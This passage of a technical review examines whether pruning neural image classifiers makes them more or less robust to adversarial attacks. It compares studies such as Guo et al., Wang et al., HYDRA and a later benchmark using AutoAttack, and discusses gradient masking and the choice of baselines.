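The theorems show that pruning can make a network either more or less sensitive, so researchers have to attack pruned networks to find out which happens in practice. The simplest case is a network that never sees an adversarial example in training or fine-tuning. Two groups attacked such networks in 2018 and reached opposite conclusions. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, found that pruning made networks harder to fool until very few weights were left. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness of Pruned Neural Networks*, found that it made them easier to fool. (They are not the Wang and colleagues who tested pruning as a privacy defence.) The groups disagree mostly because they pruned by different amounts and used different attacks.

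### How sparsity protects a linear classifier

Guo and colleagues start with a classifier that multiplies a photograph x by weights w and answers +1 or −1 according to the sign of the sum w·x. They measure its robustness in two ways. The measure r∞ is its accuracy under FGSM. The measure r₂ is the average distance from a photograph to the decision boundary, counting the distance as zero if the classifier gets the photograph wrong without an attack. If the two classes are equally common and the classifier has the same accuracy t on both, then

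r₂ = (t/2) · w·(μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖w‖₂

r∞ ≤ (t/2) · w·(μ₊ − μ₋) / (ε‖w‖₁)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages of the correctly classified photographs in the two classes, ‖w‖₂ is the length of the weight vector, and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

Suppose the classifier has 10 weights of 1 and 90 weights of 0.1, and the two average photographs differ at each input by that input's weight. Then w·(μ₊ − μ₋) is 10.9, ‖w‖₁ is 19 and ‖w‖₂ is 3.30. Deleting the 90 small weights lowers these to 10, 10 and 3.16. The ratio of w·(μ₊ − μ₋) to ‖w‖₁ rises from 0.57 to 1, while its ratio to ‖w‖₂ falls from 3.30 to 3.16. The small weights contribute little to the right answer, but an ℓ∞ attacker can change all 90 of their inputs by the maximum amount. An ℓ2 attacker has to divide a limited total change among the inputs, so it gains little from the small weights.

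The formula for r∞ gives only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that accuracy under attack rises, but the experiments agreed with it. Guo and colleagues trained ten linear classifiers to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, then repeatedly deleted a third of the remaining weights and retrained. Accuracy under FGSM tended to rise with sparsity. The distance r₂ stayed about the same or fell slightly, for example from 2.010 to 2.001 after the first round.

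### The theory for deep networks

For deep networks, Guo and colleagues use the local Lipschitz constant, which measures how steeply the gap between two class scores can change near a given photograph. They imagine deleting each weight in layer j at random with probability αⱼ and prove that

expected local Lipschitz constant ≤ c · (1 − η)

where c depends on the weights before deletion, and η rises with every αⱼ. The bound falls as sparsity rises, for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks alike. They infer that moderate pruning should make an oversized network more robust.

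This is weak support for the inference. In the proof, the factor 1 − η comes from the chance that random deletion removes all the inputs to every neuron in the last hidden layer, so that the output no longer depends on the photograph. If each neuron has 300 inputs, deleting 90% of the weights removes all of a given neuron's inputs with probability 0.9³⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10¹⁴, and this would have to happen to every neuron in the layer at once. For networks of realistic width, 1 − η is therefore practically 1. The theorem also assumes random deletion with no retraining, whereas the experiments deleted the smallest weights and retrained the rest.

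A reviewer for NeurIPS 2018, which published the paper, doubted the proof because measured robustness fell sharply beyond a certain sparsity. The theorem doesn't rule out such a fall, because it limits only the Lipschitz constant. Pruning can still shrink the gap between the class scores, which makes the network's answer easier to change.

### When the gains reverse

Guo and colleagues pruned two small networks on MNIST and two deeper ones on CIFAR-10, again in rounds with retraining. They attacked the networks with FGSM, a version of FGSM with a random first step, and two multi-step ℓ2 attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. DeepFool repeatedly treats the decision boundary as flat and moves the image towards it. Carlini–Wagner uses gradient descent to search for the smallest change that succeeds. Against both the FGSM and the ℓ2 attacks, pruned networks became more robust up to some level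 of sparsity and then less robust.

The paper gives no single figure for this turning point. It does compare two very heavily pruned MNIST networks, which Guo and colleagues downloaded ready-made, with their unpruned originals:

| Network | Sparsity | Accuracy under FGSM | Average distance found by DeepFool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet-300-100 (fully connected) | 0% | 26.6% | 1.39 |
| LeNet-300-100 | 98.2% | 38.2% | 1.11 |
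| LeNet-5 (convolutional) | 0% | 78.9% | 2.72 |
| LeNet-5 | 99.1% | 67.9% | 1.74 |

At 98.2% sparsity, LeNet-300-100 looks much more robust under FGSM, but DeepFool fools it with changes that are a fifth smaller. Testing with FGSM alone would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about ℓ2 attacks. At 99.1% sparsity, LeNet-5 is less robust by both measures. Guo and colleagues warn that robustness, especially r₂, can drop sharply while accuracy on unaltered images is still good.

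They found that robustness rose and fell in a similar way when they made the signals inside a network sparse instead of its weights. A penalty on active neurons raised the share of inactive neurons feeding LeNet-300-100's last layer from 45% to 76%, and accuracy under FGSM rose from 28.6% to 39.9%. When the share reached 95%, accuracy under FGSM fell to 21.0%, although the network still classified 98% of unaltered digits correctly.

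### Removing filters and layers

Jordao and Pedrini (2021), in *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, proposed pruning as a defence. They removed filters, layers or both from three kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10, then fine-tuned for 200 epochs on ordinary images. They attacked the networks with FGSM at 8/255. They also counted as attacks a set of corruptions, such as blur and changes in contrast, and a black square covering the middle of the picture. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy pruning added or removed:

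| Network | Parts removed | No attack | FGSM | Corruptions | Black square |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet56 | Filters | +0.60 | +3.68 | +1.58 | +2.76 |
| ResNet56 | Layers | +0.84 | +3.20 | +1.05 | +1.06 |
| ResNet56 | Both | −0.60 | +0.36 | −4.13 | +4.62 |
| MobileNetV2 | Filters | +0.37 | +0.64 | −0.60 | +3.35 |
| MobileNetV2 | Layers | +0.15 | +1.44 | −0.49 | +2.12 |
| MobileNetV2 | Both | +0.17 | +1.05 | +0.07 | +2.56 |
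| VGG16 | Filters | +0.89 | −2.21 | −1.00 | +4.86 |

After pruning, VGG16 was easier to fool with FGSM, the only attack in Jordao and Pedrini's table that uses the network's gradients. They still conclude that pruning improves robustness, and they report an average improvement of 0.63 points for VGG16 because the average includes gains on unaltered pictures and on pictures with a black square.

The largest gain under FGSM was 4.29 points, for a ResNet56 whose filters Jordao and Pedrini had scored by a different rule. All five scoring rules they tried gave gains of 3.00 to 4.29 points on this network, so the choice of rule mattered little. Pruning after training may not matter either, since networks with the pruned shape, trained from new random weights, gained 1.64 or 3.64 points, depending on how long they trained. Jordao and Pedrini did not compare the pruned networks with an unpruned one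 given 200 additional epochs of training, so some of the gain could come from the longer training.

In another test, they deleted one filter at a time from a network, without fine-tuning, and checked whether accuracy under FGSM rose. For 8% of the filters, deletion raised it without reducing accuracy on unaltered images. The share was 80% when they allowed a loss of up to one point on those images. Most of a network's filters seem unlikely to be harmful, so a more plausible explanation is that almost any disturbance slightly changes how often a one-step attack succeeds.

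### One step against many

FGSM's single step can miss an adversarial example that PGD finds. For example, in a hypothetical photograph where only one colour value matters, the correct class might score 1 higher than the next highest class. Lowering the colour value narrows this gap by 0.1 per level. Raising it widens the gap by 0.1 per level for the first two levels, then narrows it by 0.3 per level.

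With a budget of 8, FGSM follows the slope at the photograph and lowers the value by 8. The gap is then 0.2, so the network still answers correctly. Raising the value by 8 would have brought the gap to −0.6 and changed the answer. PGD's random starting point is more than two levels above the original value in 37.5% of cases. From there the slope leads upward, so PGD finds the adversarial example. With ten random starts, PGD would find it about 99% of the time.

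This is a simple case of gradient masking, since the gradient at the photograph leads the attack away from an adversarial example within the budget. Pruning and fine-tuning can change this gradient without making the network any safer, so FGSM's success rate may rise or fall even if a stronger attack would work just as well.

Wang and colleagues ran both FGSM and PGD. They pruned a small convolutional network on MNIST and a larger one, a wide residual network, on CIFAR-10. On MNIST they made the whole cut at once and fine-tuned for ten epochs. They deliberately chose the smallest network that kept its accuracy on unaltered images. (The paper gives the FGSM budgets for CIFAR-10 inconsistently, so the table describes the attacks only as the weakest and strongest of three.)

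| Dataset | Pruning | No attack | Weakest FGSM | Strongest FGSM | PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | None | 99.0% | 70.3% | 13.6% | 0.3% |
| MNIST | 98% of weights | 99.0% | 47.1% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| MNIST | 75%, by filters | 98.8% | 52.8% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 95.2% | 66.1% | 42.4% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94% of weights | 94.7% | 54.9% | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60%, by filters | 94.5% | 49.9% | 21.7% | 0.0% |

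Every pruned network did much worse than its original under FGSM, and all the networks, pruned or not, failed under PGD. On MNIST, the strongest FGSM attack had the same budget as PGD, 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The original network's 13.6% accuracy under FGSM therefore reflects the weakness of the one-step attack rather than real resistance, so the drop to 4.0% after pruning may only mean that FGSM works better on the pruned network.

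PGD can't show whether pruning changes robustness at these budgets, because accuracy can't fall much below 0.3%. The same problem affects claims that pruning helps. Pruning raised the accuracy of Jordao and Pedrini's ResNet56 from 21.6% to 25.3% under FGSM at 8/255, but ordinary networks usually get almost nothing right under a strong attack at that budget. The 3.7-point gain could disappear under PGD.

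In their review, Pavlitska and colleagues count the studies by Guo and colleagues and by Jordao and Pedrini as favourable to pruning, and say that these offer significantly more evidence than the unfavourable ones. But they point out that neither study reports PGD results, which makes the findings hard to compare. They add that Wang and colleagues never formally published their paper, because its experimental evidence was not grounded enough.

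Neither favourable paper used PGD, but this matters more for Jordao and Pedrini, who used no repeated gradient attack. Guo and colleagues used one-step attacks for their ℓ∞ results, but for ℓ2 they used DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which both take many steps. Their ResNets also show a hint of gradient masking, because some withstood DeepFool on certain images, where its later steps "make little sense" according to the paper.

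### Transferred attacks

An attacker can also build adversarial examples on one network and use them against another, which is called a transferred attack. This could happen if a company publishes a full-sized network and runs a pruned copy of it on phones. Jordao and Pedrini tested FGSM attacks in both directions and report that pruned networks were even more robust to attacks built on the original. These are the accuracies that remained:

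| Attack built on | Used against the original | Used against the pruned network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original ResNet56 | 21.60% | 32.73% |
| Pruned ResNet56 | 33.91% | 25.28% |
| Original MobileNetV2 | 24.21% | 27.17% |
| Pruned MobileNetV2 | 28.29% | 24.84% |

The pruned ResNet56 withstood 32.73% of attacks built on the original, while the original withstood 33.91% of attacks built on the pruned network. MobileNetV2 shows the same pattern. The extra resistance therefore comes from the mismatch between the attacked network and the one used to build the attack, and it doesn't require pruning. A copy retrained from different random weights would probably resist transferred attacks at least as well, since attacks built on MobileNetV2 left ResNet56 with about 70% accuracy.

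Transferred attacks can also be used to check for gradient masking. An attack that uses a network's own gradients should work better than one transferred from another network. If the transferred attack works better, the network's own gradients are probably misleading. In the table, attacks built on the target network always worked best, so there was no sign of strong masking in the pruned networks. This check can't rule out masking that affects both versions, because FGSM is a weak attack on either.

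Wang and colleagues tried a different transferred attack, in which the attacker sees only the target's answers and trains a substitute network to imitate it. Accuracy on MNIST under this attack was 59.6% for the original network, 59.2% after weight pruning and 52.6% after filter pruning. They describe both pruned networks as more vulnerable, but a 0.4-point difference in a single comparison is too small to show that weight pruning increased vulnerability.

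### Budgets small enough to show a difference

If every network fails at the usual attack budget, researchers can use a smaller budget. In *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries*, Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle (2021) chose four budgets for each attack, so that the weakest hardly affected the unpruned network and the strongest fooled it on more than half of the images. They tested nine pruning methods on four networks, removing half of the remaining weights or structures in each round and then training to convergence. They averaged all results over five training runs. Pavlitska and colleagues do not discuss this study, although it used PGD with 40 steps on networks trained on ordinary images.

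Merkle and colleagues also varied how they measured the size of a change. They used PGD for ℓ∞, the Carlini–Wagner attack for ℓ2 and the Brendel–Bethge attack for ℓ0. An ℓ0 attack limits how many pixels change but not how much each one changes. The Brendel–Bethge attack starts from a picture of another class and moves along the decision boundary towards the original photograph. The table shows results for a ResNet18 trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The pruning removed the smallest weights across the whole network.

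| Sparsity | 0% | 50% | 75% | 87.5% | 93.75% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 85.6% | 86.2% | 86.6% | 86.8% | 86.0% |
| ℓ0, up to 70 pixels | 47.7% | 48.4% | 46.2% | 38.7% | 25.1% |
| ℓ2, budget 15 | 47.7% | 46.4% | 48.2% | 47.3% | 39.1% |
| ℓ∞, budget 1/255 | 34.8% | 37.7% | 34.7% | 25.8% | 15.8% |

At 93.75% sparsity, the network was slightly more accurate than the original on unaltered images, but its accuracy under PGD had fallen by more than half. This pattern explains much of the disagreement between the two groups in 2018. Wang and colleagues pruned as far as accuracy on unaltered images allowed, by which point robustness has already dropped. Guo and colleagues tested their networks from light pruning onwards and saw robustness rise before it fell.

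The gains at 50% sparsity are much less certain than the losses at high sparsity. Merkle and colleagues attacked the ResNet18 on only 256 images, so even the largest gain for this pruning method, 3.36 points, amounts to fewer than nine images. The pruned networks also had more training than the original, since each round added as many as 150 epochs. Deleting half of the weights at random raised accuracy on unaltered images by about 2.1 points, compared with 0.6 for deleting the smallest half. Extra training is a likely cause of these gains in accuracy, as Jin and colleagues found for light pruning on datasets without added noise, and it could also explain the small gains in robustness.

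The results for ℓ2 attacks are harder to explain. When Merkle and colleagues removed whole filters, the networks often withstood the Carlini–Wagner attack better than the original, even at high sparsity, but heavy pruning of any kind did considerable harm under PGD. The filter-pruned networks also lost accuracy on unaltered images, which makes their better results under attack more surprising. Merkle and colleagues call the finding intriguing and leave it to further research. They ran only one ℓ2 attack, so it isn't clear whether the networks were harder to fool in general or only with that attack. They simply assert that gradient masking "is not an issue in the pruning setting". A second ℓ2 attack, or one that uses no gradients, could have tested this.

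Their tentative explanation for the gains from light pruning resembles the smoothing argument. They suggest that adversarial examples may exploit "blind spots", regions where the training data are sparse, and that light pruning may mostly remove the parts of the network responsible for them. The sink dog lies in such a region. But losing memorised labels is unlikely to have caused the gains, which appeared at 50 to 75% sparsity, where pruned networks can usually still fit planted wrong labels. If pruning did close some pockets in the decision boundary at 93.75% sparsity, the benefit was too small to offset the other damage. However, nobody measured memorisation in these networks, and the wrong-label experiments used other networks and datasets.

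Tests by Barsbey and colleagues in 2025, including AutoAttack on one network, suggest that heavy compression carries a similar risk, though most of the networks they tested were compressible rather than pruned. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* reports that controllers for simulated walking machines also did best at intermediate sparsity, where they kept at least 95% of their normal performance. But a controller has no decision boundary between classes, so the cause may be different.

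### Corrupted images

Pruned networks can also become more or less accurate on images with noise, blur or bad weather. Hooker and colleagues found large losses on such images, but Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, showed that the result depends on the pruning method. They trained networks of several sizes on CIFAR-10, pruned them to between 50 and 95% sparsity, and tested them on CIFAR-10-C, a copy of the test set with 15 kinds of corruption. They compared six methods of three types:

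- Traditional pruning removes the smallest weights once after training and fine-tunes the rest, or removes them gradually during training, as Hooker and colleagues did.
- Rewinding prunes in rounds and resets the learning rate after each one, as Jin and colleagues did. One version also resets the weights.
- Pruning at initialisation never trains the weights. It uses the training data to choose which of the network's random weights to keep, and one of the two methods also reduces each weight to one of two values.

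Traditional pruning lowered accuracy on corrupted images, especially at high sparsity. Rewinding raised it moderately and slightly improved accuracy on unaltered images. Pruning at initialisation raised accuracy on corrupted images the most, even in some cases where accuracy on unaltered images fell a little.

Training time may explain part of the advantage of rewinding. If each round removes a fifth of the remaining weights, it takes 14 rounds to reach 95% sparsity, and each round repeats nearly the whole training run, whereas the unpruned networks trained only once. Training time can't explain the gains from pruning at initialisation, where the weights never change. In *Understanding Robustness Lottery*, Li, Liu and colleagues compared the internal representations of networks pruned in different ways and found that those of untrained subnetworks had a markedly different shape from those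 of normally trained ones. Neither group could explain why some methods help and others do harm.

Diffenderfer and colleagues also added wave patterns of a single frequency to the test images, to check that the results weren't specific to the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. For a convolutional network at 80% sparsity, pruning at initialisation reduced the error rate by up to 50 percentage points at some frequencies, while traditional pruning raised it by up to 10 points at others. These patterns are closer to an attack than fog or blur, because each one tests the network in a particular direction, but the researchers didn't choose them to suit the network or the photograph.

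Even large gains on corrupted images do not show whether a network is harder to attack. For example, the two layers used earlier to illustrate concentrated weights both have 400 inputs and the same total size, but one has 400 singular values of 1 and the other has four of 10. A random input change of length 1 spreads over all 400 directions, so its component in the four directions that the concentrated layer magnifies has a length of only about 0.1. The layer multiplies this component by 10, so its output changes by about 1, the same as the other layer's. The two layers would therefore appear equally robust in a test with random noise. But an attack along one of the four directions would change the concentrated layer's output ten times as much as the other layer's.

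Jordao and Pedrini's results show the same mismatch in real networks. Removing filters from VGG16 improved accuracy by 4.86 points when a black square covered part of the picture, but lowered it by 2.21 points under FGSM. Removing both filters and layers from ResNet56 lowered accuracy by 4.13 points on corrupted images but barely changed it under FGSM. Their ImageNet comparison of pruning with other defences used only corrupted images, so the 1.14-point gain they report there is not evidence of resistance to attack.

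## Attacks on pruned networks trained to resist attack

Adversarially trained networks typically still classify 40 to 55% of CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly under a strong attack at 8/255, so they have more robustness to lose than ordinary networks. If the capacity argument is right, pruning should also damage them more. Several groups have tried to prune them without losing robustness. Whether they succeeded depends partly on what they compared the pruned networks with.

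### Pruning before, during or after adversarial training

In 2025, Piras and colleagues published a survey of 26 methods of pruning for robustness. Fifteen prune after adversarial training, six before it and five during it. Methods that prune afterwards usually train the full network adversarially, delete weights and fine-tune the rest on adversarial examples. Those that prune beforehand search briefly for a promising sparse network, then train it adversarially. Those that prune during adversarial training remove weights as they go and can restore some of them.

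Pruning after adversarial training may damage the robust boundary the network has learned, which fine-tuning then has to repair. Pruning before adversarial training avoids this, but the network has to find a robust boundary with few weights. Pruning during training lets the weights adapt to the cuts, but requires choosing what to remove before the network is fully trained.

### Large and small networks as baselines

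Comparing a pruned network with the full one shows how much robustness pruning removes, while comparing it with an equally small network trained from scratch shows whether starting with a large network helped. The pruned network is often less robust than the full one but much more robust than the one trained from scratch, so pruning can look like a failure or a success depending on the comparison.

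Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, used both baselines. These are their results for a small network on MNIST:

| How they obtained the small network | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training from scratch | 98.25% | 0% |
| Adversarial training from scratch | 11.35% | 11.35% |
| Adversarial training and pruning of a network four times as wide | 96.22% | 89.41% |

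Images of the digit 1 make up exactly 11.35% of the MNIST test set, so the second network had probably learned to answer "1" to everything. The pruned network is the same size and resists most attacks, so a network of this size can represent a robust classifier, although Ye and colleagues conclude that the second network lacked the capacity for robustness. Adversarial training from scratch failed to find such a classifier. Dong and colleagues similarly found that PGD training failed to fit random labels until they changed the training procedure. The extra weights may therefore matter more for learning a robust boundary than for keeping it.

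Ye and colleagues combined pruning and adversarial training with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). This method keeps the trained weights θ, a sparse copy z and a running total u of the differences between them. It repeats three steps:

1. Train θ on adversarial examples, with an added penalty of (ρ/2)·‖θ − z + u‖² that pulls θ towards the sparse copy. The number ρ sets the strength of the pull.
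2. Make a new sparse copy z by keeping the largest entries of θ + u and setting the rest to zero.
3. Add θ − z to u.

Suppose the robust loss holds a weight at 0.03 while the sparse copy sets it to zero. The running total then grows by 0.03 each round, which strengthens the pull towards zero. If the weight still doesn't shrink, its entry in θ + u eventually becomes large enough for the sparse copy to include it. A small weight that the network needs for robustness can therefore survive, whereas simple magnitude pruning would delete it.

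Ye and colleagues also found that an adversarially trained VGG-16 has fewer weights near zero than an ordinarily trained one, which suggests that it is harder to prune. Deleting individual weights preserved accuracy and robustness better than deleting whole filters.

Gui, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness*, combined pruning with two other kinds of compression. They write each layer's weight matrix as

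W = UV + C

and limit the total number of non-zero entries in U, V and C over all layers. They also limit each of these matrices to 2ᵇ different non-zero values, so that each value takes only b bits to store. If the limit allows 5% of the original number of weights, and each takes 8 bits instead of 32, the values need one eightieth of the original space, not counting the record of their positions. Gui and colleagues then train the network adversarially within these limits, also using ADMM.

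They tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and report that it balanced size, accuracy and robustness better than applying existing compression methods and adversarial training one after the other. Pavlitska and colleagues draw the lesson that compression can preserve robustness if the method takes robustness into account, while naive compression may reduce it.

Gui and colleagues' results are weaker evidence about pruning itself, because W need not be sparse. In a layer with 400 inputs and 400 outputs, one full column of U and the matching row of V contain 800 numbers, but their product has 160,000 non-zero weights. The product also has rank one, which makes it compressible, and Barsbey and colleagues found that compressible networks stay less robust than others even after adversarial training.

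### Learning which weights to keep

The smallest weights are not necessarily the least important ones under attack. In 2020, Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, in *HYDRA*, therefore let the robust loss decide which weights to keep:

1. They train the full network adversarially for 100 epochs.
2. They give each weight a starting score proportional to the weight itself, rescaled within its layer.
3. They freeze the weights and train the scores on adversarial examples for 20 epochs. When the network classifies a photograph, only the weights with the largest scores are switched on, but the program updates every score.
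4. They keep the top-scoring share of the weights, delete the rest and fine-tune adversarially for another 100 epochs.

The third step needs an approximation because a weight is either on or off, so a small change in its score usually has no effect. The program computes the gradient as though the weight faded in smoothly as its score rose. Suppose a weight of 0.02 is switched off, and raising the value in its place from zero would reduce the loss at a rate of 5 per unit. Switching the weight on would lower the loss by about 0.02 × 5 = 0.1, so the program raises its score.

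The table shows results for a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives accuracy without an attack, then accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts at 8/255. The full network scored 82.7% and 51.9%.

| Sparsity | HYDRA | Magnitude pruning | Small network trained from scratch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 80.5% / 49.5% | 78.8% / 47.7% | 74.7% / 45.6% |
| 95% | 78.9% / 48.7% | 76.7% / 45.2% | 71.5% / 42.3% |
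| 99% | 73.2% / 41.7% | 63.2% / 34.1% | 34.4% / 24.6% |

At 99% sparsity, the HYDRA network was 10.2 points less robust than the full network but 17.1 points more robust than the small network trained from scratch. Most of the 10.2-point loss came from lower accuracy on unattacked photographs. Pruning hardly increased the number of correct answers that an attack could overturn, as attacks lowered accuracy by 30.8 points in the full network and 31.5 in the HYDRA network.

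Part of HYDRA's success comes from magnitude pruning, since its starting scores rank the weights by size. When Sehwag and colleagues started from random scores instead, robust accuracy at 90% sparsity was about 45%, lower than with plain magnitude pruning. At 99% sparsity it was between 36% and 37%, slightly higher than with magnitude pruning. The size of a weight therefore seems to be a decent guide to its importance until very few weights are kept.

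How much robust accuracy a network loses to pruning also depends on its spare capacity. At 90% sparsity, a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 lost 2.0 points, while a much wider version lost only 0.3. On ImageNet, a harder task, robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255 fell from 32.0% to 21.4% at 95% sparsity and to 13.0% at 99%. Deleting half of the filters in VGG-16 lowered robust accuracy from about 51% to 38.0%, even with learned scores, which was a larger drop than from deleting 95% of its individual weights.

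Pruning occasionally raised robust accuracy. On SVHN, removing 90% of a wide residual network's weights raised it from 60.1% to 62.8%, though the pruned network had another 100 epochs of training. Sehwag and colleagues also measured verified robust accuracy, the share of photographs for which a calculation proves that no attack within the budget can succeed. For one CIFAR-10 network, this rose from 47.7% to 49.6% at 90% sparsity. A weak attack can't explain this gain, but the pruned network may be easier to verify without being more robust.

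In their most surprising experiment, they took a VGG-16 trained only on ordinary photographs, which had a robust accuracy of 0%, and used the robust loss to choose half of its weights for deletion. Robust accuracy rose to 43.5% without any fine-tuning of the remaining weights. The search for which weights to delete used adversarial examples, so it was itself a form of adversarial training, and the result doesn't show that deleting weights generally makes an ordinary network robust.

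### Testing the methods under the same attacks

Each group chose its own networks and attacks to test its method. To compare the methods fairly, Piras and colleagues ran 11 of them on ResNet18 and VGG16 with CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Some methods can remove either single weights or whole filters, and the team tested each combination at three sparsities, for a planned total of 168 networks. They attacked the full test set with AutoAttack at 8/255. They also used HO-FMN, an attack that searches for the smallest change that fools the network, to compare robustness over a range of perturbation budgets.

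Only 9 of the 26 papers that Piras and colleagues surveyed had used AutoAttack, although a few came out before it existed. Where a paper had reported only PGD results at a similar sparsity, the new robust accuracy was 1.7 to 6.4 points lower. Piras and colleagues conclude that the papers had overestimated robustness. Some of the difference may instead come from retraining the networks, since for two other methods they missed the published results by roughly 5 and 15 points.

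They also tested magnitude pruning, both on its own and with LAMP, a rule that takes little compute and uses the sizes of the weights to decide how many to remove from each layer. The table compares these with four specialised methods on a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. HARP, by Zhao and Wressnegger, learns scores much as HYDRA does, but also learns how sparse each layer should be. Flying Bird, from *Sparsity Winning Twice* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), removes and restores weights during adversarial training. All figures are robust accuracies under AutoAttack.

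| Method | Before pruning | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Magnitude pruning | – | 39.69% | 37.57% | 30.04% |
| Magnitude pruning with LAMP | – | 42.19% | 39.94% | 36.98% |
| Ye and colleagues | 44.42% | 43.68% | 42.56% | 37.21% |
| HYDRA | 46.92% | 43.34% | 42.45% | 38.80% |
| HARP | 49.48% | 45.40% | 45.69% | 45.50% |
| Flying Bird | – | 46.49% | 46.10% | 42.02% |

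The benchmark has 60 results from ten specialised methods for pruning single weights on CIFAR-10. Of these results, 48 were better than plain magnitude pruning, but only 37 were better than magnitude pruning with LAMP. Some of the leads are small, such as Ye and colleagues' 0.23 points at 99% sparsity, which is less than the sampling error of about half a point. Three of the ten methods, including Flying Bird, also delete the smallest weights and differ mainly in when they do it, so the count compares whole procedures rather than scoring rules alone.

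HYDRA, HARP and Flying Bird beat magnitude pruning with LAMP in every case, so a specialised method can be worth using. But LAMP alone raised the robust accuracy of magnitude pruning by 2.4 to 6.9 points, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from choosing a suitable sparsity for each layer. Piras and colleagues think this choice also explains why HARP and Flying Bird did best at 99% sparsity.

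The ranking depends on the baseline here too. At 90% sparsity, Ye and colleagues' method lost only 0.7 points compared with its own unpruned network, while HARP lost 4.1. HARP still finished ahead because its unpruned network was 5 points more robust. Its lead is more convincing at 99% sparsity, where it lost 4.0 points and Ye and colleagues' method lost 7.2. The ranking also changes with the attack budget. HARP was usually the most robust at small budgets, Flying Bird around 8/255 and HYDRA at larger ones.

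### Making the choice of weights more stable

Learned scores can make the choice of weights unstable. If two weights near the cut-off have scores of 0.501 and 0.500, a change of 0.002 in one of them can reverse their order, so that the program keeps a different weight. Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *S2AP*, looked for scores that would still give a low robust loss after small changes:

min over s of [ max over z of L(w ⊙ M(s + z)) ]

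s stands for the scores, w for the frozen weights and L for the robust loss. M switches on the top-scoring weights, and z is a change to the scores, limited in each layer to a small fraction of their size. In each update, the program first shifts the scores in the direction that raises the loss. It then computes the gradient at the shifted scores, uses it to update the scores and removes the shift.

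They added the method to HYDRA and HARP and tested three networks at sparsities of 80 to 99%. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose in 23 of 24 comparisons, by 0.7 points on average, with changes ranging from −0.27 to +1.31 points. On SVHN it rose in 20 of 24, but the changes ranged from −5.1 to +11.2 points. The largest swings came from one wide residual network, for which ordinary HYDRA scored 36.3% at 90% sparsity and 44.0% at 95%. Training was probably unstable in these runs, so the gain of 11.2 points is weak evidence for the method. On a small vision transformer, the gains were 1.1 to 1.4 points.

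S2AP had a much larger effect on some networks before fine-tuning than after it. When HARP removed 99% of a VGG16's weights, S2AP raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 24.2% to 36.4% before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the network reached 41.4% without S2AP and 42.0% with it. Fine-tuning had made up for nearly all of the harm from choosing worse weights, even though the S2AP version also used an improved fine-tuning procedure.

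### Deleting weights without retraining

Hardware faults provide a test of removing weights without fine-tuning. A stuck-at-zero fault permanently holds a weight at zero, which has the same effect as pruning it, except that nobody chooses the weight or retrains the network. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) simulated such faults in a small convolutional network for MNIST. They trained the network adversarially, pruned its smallest weights, retrained it and then set growing shares of the remaining weights to zero at random. The table gives accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.3, with the standard deviation over five runs.

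| Sparsity from pruning | No faults | 40% of remaining weights faulty | 80% of remaining weights faulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 91.2% ± 0.9 | 60.5% ± 29.5 | 11.3% ± 0.2 |
| 20% | 92.3% ± 1.5 | 71.1% ± 10.6 | 11.9% ± 1.1 |
| 40% | 91.3% ± 1.3 | 81.1% ± 4.7 | 12.5% ± 2.0 |
| 60% | 92.3% ± 1.3 | 79.0% ± 7.4 | 11.4% ± 0.1 |
| 80% | 89.6% ± 1.3 | 54.8% ± 17.8 | 11.8% ± 1.5 |

Pruning 40% of the weights and retraining left robust accuracy at 91.3%, while random faults in 40% of an unpruned network's weights reduced it to 60.5% on average. The choice of weights, the retraining, or both could explain the difference. Pruned networks did not tolerate faults clearly better or worse than unpruned ones. The networks pruned by 40% and 60% look best at the middle fault rate, but with only five runs and large variation between runs, this could easily be chance.

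Dangarikar and Merkel also found that once more than about 20% of the weights were faulty, adversarially trained networks were clearly less accurate on unaltered digits than ordinarily trained ones. This agrees with Ye and colleagues' observation that adversarially trained networks have fewer weights near zero. With fewer such weights, a random deletion is more likely to remove an important one.

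### Sparse training and robust overfitting

The main aim of all these experiments was to lose as little robustness as possible. Chen and colleagues instead asked whether sparsity could improve adversarial training by reducing robust overfitting, which Lee and colleagues traced largely to hard training examples. If sparsity stops a network from memorising such examples, the network should stay more robust on test photographs. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, Liao and colleagues had earlier found that sparsity improved robustness in adversarial training.

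Chen and colleagues tested three methods of their own. Robust Bird trains a network on ordinary photographs for a few epochs and records after each epoch which weights magnitude pruning would remove. Once that set of weights stops changing much, it prunes the network and starts adversarial training. Flying Bird starts adversarial training with a random sparse network. At regular intervals, it removes the smallest weights and restores an equal number of deleted ones, choosing those with the largest gradients. Flying Bird+ also adjusts the sparsity, removing more weights when the gap between training and test performance keeps growing and restoring more when the validation loss stops changing.

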